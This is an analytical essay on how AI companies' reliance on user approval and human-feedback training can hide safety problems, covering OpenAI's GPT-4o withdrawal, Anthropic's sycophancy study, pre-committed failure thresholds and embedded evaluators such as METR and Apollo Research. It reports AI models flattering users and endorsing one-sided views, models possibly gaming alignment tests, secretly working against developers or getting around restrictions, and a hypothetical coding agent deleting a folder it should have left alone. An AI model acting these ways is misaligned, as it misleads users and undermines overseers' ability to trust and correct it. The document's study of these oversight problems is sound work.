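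GPT-5 was safer in some important ways. A team from Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that it responded better in simulated mental health crises. It still had trouble when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

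Within days of the protests, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying subscribers. Sam Altman made further concessions in mid-October, when he announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be more like a friend again. Users could choose a personality for it, such as "friendly" or "quirky."

That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

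This resembles the first use of method B. OpenAI had adopted a safer but less popular model, and within about two months its product chief treated the lower appeal as an emergency. A company under such pressure might give up on a safer design before learning to make it appealing.

But OpenAI did not make GPT-4o the default again, and on February 13, 2026, it withdrew the model from ChatGPT a second time, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI also said that people who missed the model's warmth had influenced the personality of newer models. The company had another reason to withdraw GPT-4o, since by November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

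The low figure does not show how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been free and easy to find. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1 percent could mean several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had separately estimated that 0.15 percent of users, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though not necessarily to GPT-4o. Still, the company eventually withdrew the model, so some customers' attachment to it delayed the change but did not prevent it.

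Not every concession to those customers reduced safety, either. Cheng and colleagues' work on tone suggests that a company can make a model friendlier without making it more willing to endorse delusions. The number of people who returned doesn't show whether OpenAI did this.

### Is training on human feedback entrenched?

Keeping a popular model for longer is a smaller commitment than training every model the same way. There are some reasons to think AI companies are committed to training on human feedback.

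The method helped turn a research demonstration into ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Companies have since built software for collecting ratings, trained preference models to predict them, and hired people who know how to use both. Much of this would be less valuable under a very different method. A researcher who proposed one would have to compete with years of practice, and early results might look as poor as B's first three.

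Popular products also produce more feedback, so this method has increasing returns. If 50 percent of users approve of a response and a company tests two versions with 10,000 people each, it can measure the difference in approval to within about 1.4 percentage points. With a million people in each group, the margin falls to 0.14 points. The result is ten times as precise, but no more informative about what the model does where users aren't looking. Over time, the commercial measure may come to look much more scientific than a small team's alignment tests.

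The history of light-water reactors also suggests a risk in extending human feedback from short conversations to long unsupervised tasks. If companies do this because it is the method they know best, it may suit the new tasks less well than it suited conversations.

The argument against lock-in is that training has already changed a great deal. Besides human ratings, companies now use written principles, automatic tests of code and, for GPT-5, a penalty for sycophancy. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and said it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

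AI companies are also better placed to escape lock-in than the adopters in Arthur's model. They own their methods, can test several at once on small models, and keep the profits if a new one works. They replace their models every few months, while an airline may fly the same planes for decades. If a new method were much better and its benefits were easy to see, several wealthy companies would have strong reasons to adopt it.

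These changes are good evidence that companies are not locked into human feedback as their only training method, but weaker evidence that it no longer influences their products. Anthropic, for example, has added written principles but still uses human ratings. OpenAI's statement that it is exploring new methods does not show how much its products use them or whether they work.

A company can also change how it trains models without changing how it judges them. Suppose two training methods produce models with the following scores, but the company's user tests measure only approval.

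| Training method | User approval | Good behavior where nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 70 | 50 |
| Newer method | 66 | 80 |

A company that chooses by approval will keep the older method. In the first example, a patient firm would eventually have seen B overtake A, because both affected the result it was measuring, but patience may not help here. With practice, the company might raise the newer method's approval to 72 by making its models more agreeable, and lose some of the good behavior. It would then adopt the newer method while still putting approval ahead of good behavior.

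OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits this concern better than it fits the idea that a company can't change its training. OpenAI made a less sycophantic model within months, then worried that the model wasn't attracting enough people. However, the "Code Orange" message shows what one product chief wanted in one month, and we can't tell from a growth target which safety tests a new model also had to pass.

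A more basic problem with calling human feedback a competency trap is that the term implies companies are neglecting a superior method, and nobody has demonstrated one for highly capable models. As with reactors, the alternatives have had less development, so their current results don't show how good they could become. Better evidence of a trap would be a company that found another method produced safer behavior in its own tests, could afford to develop it, and dropped it because users liked its first version less. Facebook did something similar when it weakened a change to its news feed that had reduced visits. No public record shows an AI company doing this with a training method, although companies rarely publish the methods they abandon.

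## What keeps a company from being misled?

A company that knows its user tests measure only approval still has to find better evidence, and act on it even when sales and ratings are good. AI companies have tried several ways of doing this. Most are less than two years old, so it is easier to explain how they work and could fail than to say what they have achieved.

### Letting a warning stop a launch

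OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it had launched because users in a trial liked it, and then announced changes to its review process. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

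This rule might have stopped the April update, but testers are sometimes uneasy about a good model. Suppose a company considers 20 updates in a year, and four of them make its model more sycophantic. Testers object to half of those four and a tenth of the other 16. On average, their objections would stop two bad updates and 1.6 good ones. To lose fewer good updates, the company could hold an update for a few days after an objection and test for the specific problem.

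There is no public record of OpenAI stopping a launch because testers disliked a model that users preferred. In August 2026, it paused parts of its work on the Astra model, which Axios wrote might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns. However, OpenAI was already checking its most advanced models for that kind of risk before it made the promise. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that OpenAI has broken that promise, because companies rarely announce the updates they hold back. OpenAI could let outsiders check by publishing, for each launch, whether testers objected and how it responded.

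The rule also works only if managers respect it. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers the night before *Challenger*'s last flight. If managers at an AI company overrule their testers often enough, the testers may stop objecting.

### Measuring what ratings miss

Anthropic has tried to measure sycophancy directly in everyday use. Its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in roughly 38,000 of them people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly.

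The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. It made up 12 percent of the requests for guidance and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude often agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and users have little reason to click thumbs-down on such a reply.

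Anthropic thought pressure from users was part of the cause. People disputed Claude's answers in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with 15 percent on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of the conversations where people pushed back and 9 percent of those where they didn't. But these averages explain little of the difference. At those rates, the expected share of sycophantic conversations would be

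0.15 × 18 + 0.85 × 9 = 10.4 percent in other areas

0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9 = 10.9 percent for relationships

The extra pushback accounts for only half a percentage point. Either Claude gives in much more easily when the subject is a relationship, or something else matters more, such as hearing only one side.

Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on the ways people push back and used them to train newer models, while a separate copy of Claude graded the responses. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. This is good evidence of progress under difficult conditions, but it doesn't show that the everyday rate fell from 25 to 12.5 percent. Anthropic does not claim that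 the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models.

If the company had relied on ratings alone, it might have increased flattery instead of reducing it. Zvi Mowshowitz later wrote that people had disliked Opus 4.7, although there is no evidence that reduced flattery was the reason.

A new measure can also mislead a company once models are trained to score well on it. Claude models graded both the training and the test, so if they miss a subtle kind of flattery, the training may not remove it and the test will not find it. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o on users' clicks and then relied partly on clicks to test it. More generally, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught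 their models to game alignment tests.

A company can protect itself by keeping a measure that never influences training, such as human review of a random sample of conversations. To estimate a rate near 9 percent to within one percentage point, reviewers would need to read about 3,100 conversations. A large company could easily afford this, but privacy is an obstacle. Anthropic's researchers checked some grades by hand, using only conversations that users had agreed to share through the feedback button, and those users may not be typical. Even a separate measure would gradually lose its value if the company kept choosing whichever model scored best on it.

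### Asking users months later

A conversation cannot show what the user did next. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance. Such follow-up could matter a great deal, because research by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic cites, found that people are very likely to follow an AI model's guidance even when the stakes are high.

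The experiments on chatbot users described earlier lasted about four weeks at most. To measure longer-term effects, a company could randomly assign two models to two groups of users and ask both groups, six months later, whether they regretted decisions they had made with the model's help. If 10 percent of users had regrets with one model and 12 percent with the other, the company would need about 3,800 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 40 percent of users replied, it would have to start with about 9,600 in each group.

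Nonresponse is a bigger problem for a survey than sample size. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users were harmed, but only 40 percent of them answer, compared with 60 percent of the others. The company will hear from 80 harmed users and 480 unharmed ones, and will estimate the rate of harm at 14 percent instead of 20. Some users will also misjudge whether they were harmed. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, and they might report no regret months later. A survey should therefore also ask about events, such as whether someone left a job, stopped a treatment or lost touch with a friend.

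The results would also arrive late. Anthropic releases a new model every three to four months, so a six-month study would describe a model that many people no longer use. The study could still reveal problems with a training method the company planned to use again.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before a launch, a company can write down what result would show that its alignment method is failing. Without such a statement, it can usually find some encouraging figure afterward. Suppose a method has no effect, and the company tracks 20 independent measures that each have a 5 percent chance of showing an apparent improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is

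1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 percent.

The clearest recent example of a company committing itself in this way concerns the speed of AI research, not alignment. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate research and development. In August 2026, the company's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

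The threshold was useful because it gave outsiders something definite to dispute. But a threshold is hard to enforce when the measurement is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A company with a limit of two could use these results to argue either that it had crossed the limit or that it hadn't. It would also need a rule for what to do when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, which is the question of the burden of proof again.

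For alignment, companies have been less specific. Cotra argues that their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to disprove cleanly. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organization, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. It is now examining four such claims at OpenAI:

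- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control;
- strong tests do not bring out such behavior;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. But if the fourth claim is false, the company might not recognize an attempt, so seeing none is only weak evidence for the third.

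Cotra thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as they can. But even a crude failure condition can help in the meantime. For example, a company could promise to retrain a model if more than one in 10,000 of its monitored outputs involved an attempt to get around a restriction. It should use a separate rule for abandoning a training method, and that rule should allow more time, since a better method may perform poorly until the company has practiced it.

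### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can give a company bad news without risking their own sales. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that these evaluators need to work inside the company, because testing only a finished model misses what happens earlier. A misaligned model could do damage while staff use it internally, long before release. Apollo Research writes that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

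On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as such information.

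METR's first report under close access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November and estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected its evidence, but readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

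METR took no payment for the work, but Bot Mutiny describes other pressures on METR's independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, which could have helped show how much commercial pressure was affecting its safety work.

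In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what OpenAI has asked each to do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
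| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without detection | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |
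| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request to see more. But Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

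Two of the restrictions could keep important warnings from being published. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Under that rule, an evaluator who had heard the Model Behavior team's doubts in April 2025 might have had to ask OpenAI for permission to report them, although it could have disclosed a refusal. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that most worried the employees who spoke to Mills.

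In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, whose power comes from the government and not from the bank. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by mid-December 2026, how governments might help fund evaluators like METR and protect their independence.

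Evaluators with limited independence can still provide useful evidence. Suppose a company starts out 50 percent confident that its alignment method is sound, and evaluators give a clean report on 90 percent of sound methods. If they also give one to 20 percent of seriously flawed methods, a clean report raises the company's confidence to 82 percent. If they pass half of the flawed methods because they fear losing access, a clean report raises it to only 64 percent, which is still higher than the 52 percent that followed from strong sales in the earlier example.

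Outside reviewers can also influence how a company describes its risks. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report. The second version took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

### Learning from disasters that almost happened

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that organizations that rarely have a disaster can learn from events that nearly became one. They suggested treating what happened as one of many possible outcomes and studying the others too, including "hypothetical histories" of events that never took place. They also recognized that a near miss is ambiguous. When two planes almost collide, one person may conclude that flying is dangerous and another that the safeguards work. To decide between them, an organization has to find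 out whether a safeguard or luck prevented the collision.

Aviation has a system for collecting such events. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those at other airlines.

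The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report voluntarily to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more people trust the system.

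Reports help only if people take them seriously. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes a simple way to stop people from excusing managers who escape disaster by luck. Participants who were told they would have to justify their judgment to upper management judged a lucky manager as harshly as one whose mission had failed. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that the way a near miss is described also matters, since people took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened than as one that didn't happen.

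Both changes would be cheap for an AI company to adopt, though experiments with imagined situations cannot show whether the effect lasts.

METR considered two of its own security incidents near misses, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR observed attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. In response, METR spent more on security and published an account of both incidents.

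AI companies can also run the hypothetical histories that March and his coauthors could only imagine. Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder it should have left alone, but a backup happens to exist. The company can repeat the task 1,000 times in a simulation with no backup. If the agent destroys the data in 30 of those runs, the risk in that situation is about 3 percent, provided the agent behaves in the simulation as it would in real work.

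Sharing these lessons between companies is harder. Cotra writes that AI developers learn about each other's work mainly from publications, because social and legal barriers make it difficult to exchange details privately. A neutral body could collect reports and remove the companies' names, as NASA does for airlines. But so few companies build the most capable models that readers might easily guess which one a report described.

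### What checking costs

A company that stops to investigate a problem may fall behind one that does not. METR's study took eleven weeks, nearly as long as Anthropic usually takes between model releases, so waiting for a study like that before every launch would slow a company down considerably. Such studies are better suited to examining a training method that the company will use for several models.

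The faster a company is improving its models, the more progress it loses by pausing. If it is improving them twice as fast as before, it loses as much in a three-month pause as it used to lose in six months. But evidence about older models also goes out of date sooner, so the company has more need to check the new ones.

A company can apply many of these remedies, such as writing a failure condition, grading a sample of conversations or following up with users, without delaying other work. The delay comes when it finds a problem and acts on it. Companies sometimes accept that delay voluntarily. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

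She argues that reducing the risk in a lasting way will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. A rival would then gain less from ignoring a warning, because the same test result would require it to stop too. But if every company trained its models to meet the same standard, the models could all learn to pass the same flawed test. Regulators or evaluators would need to keep some of their tests secret and replace them regularly.
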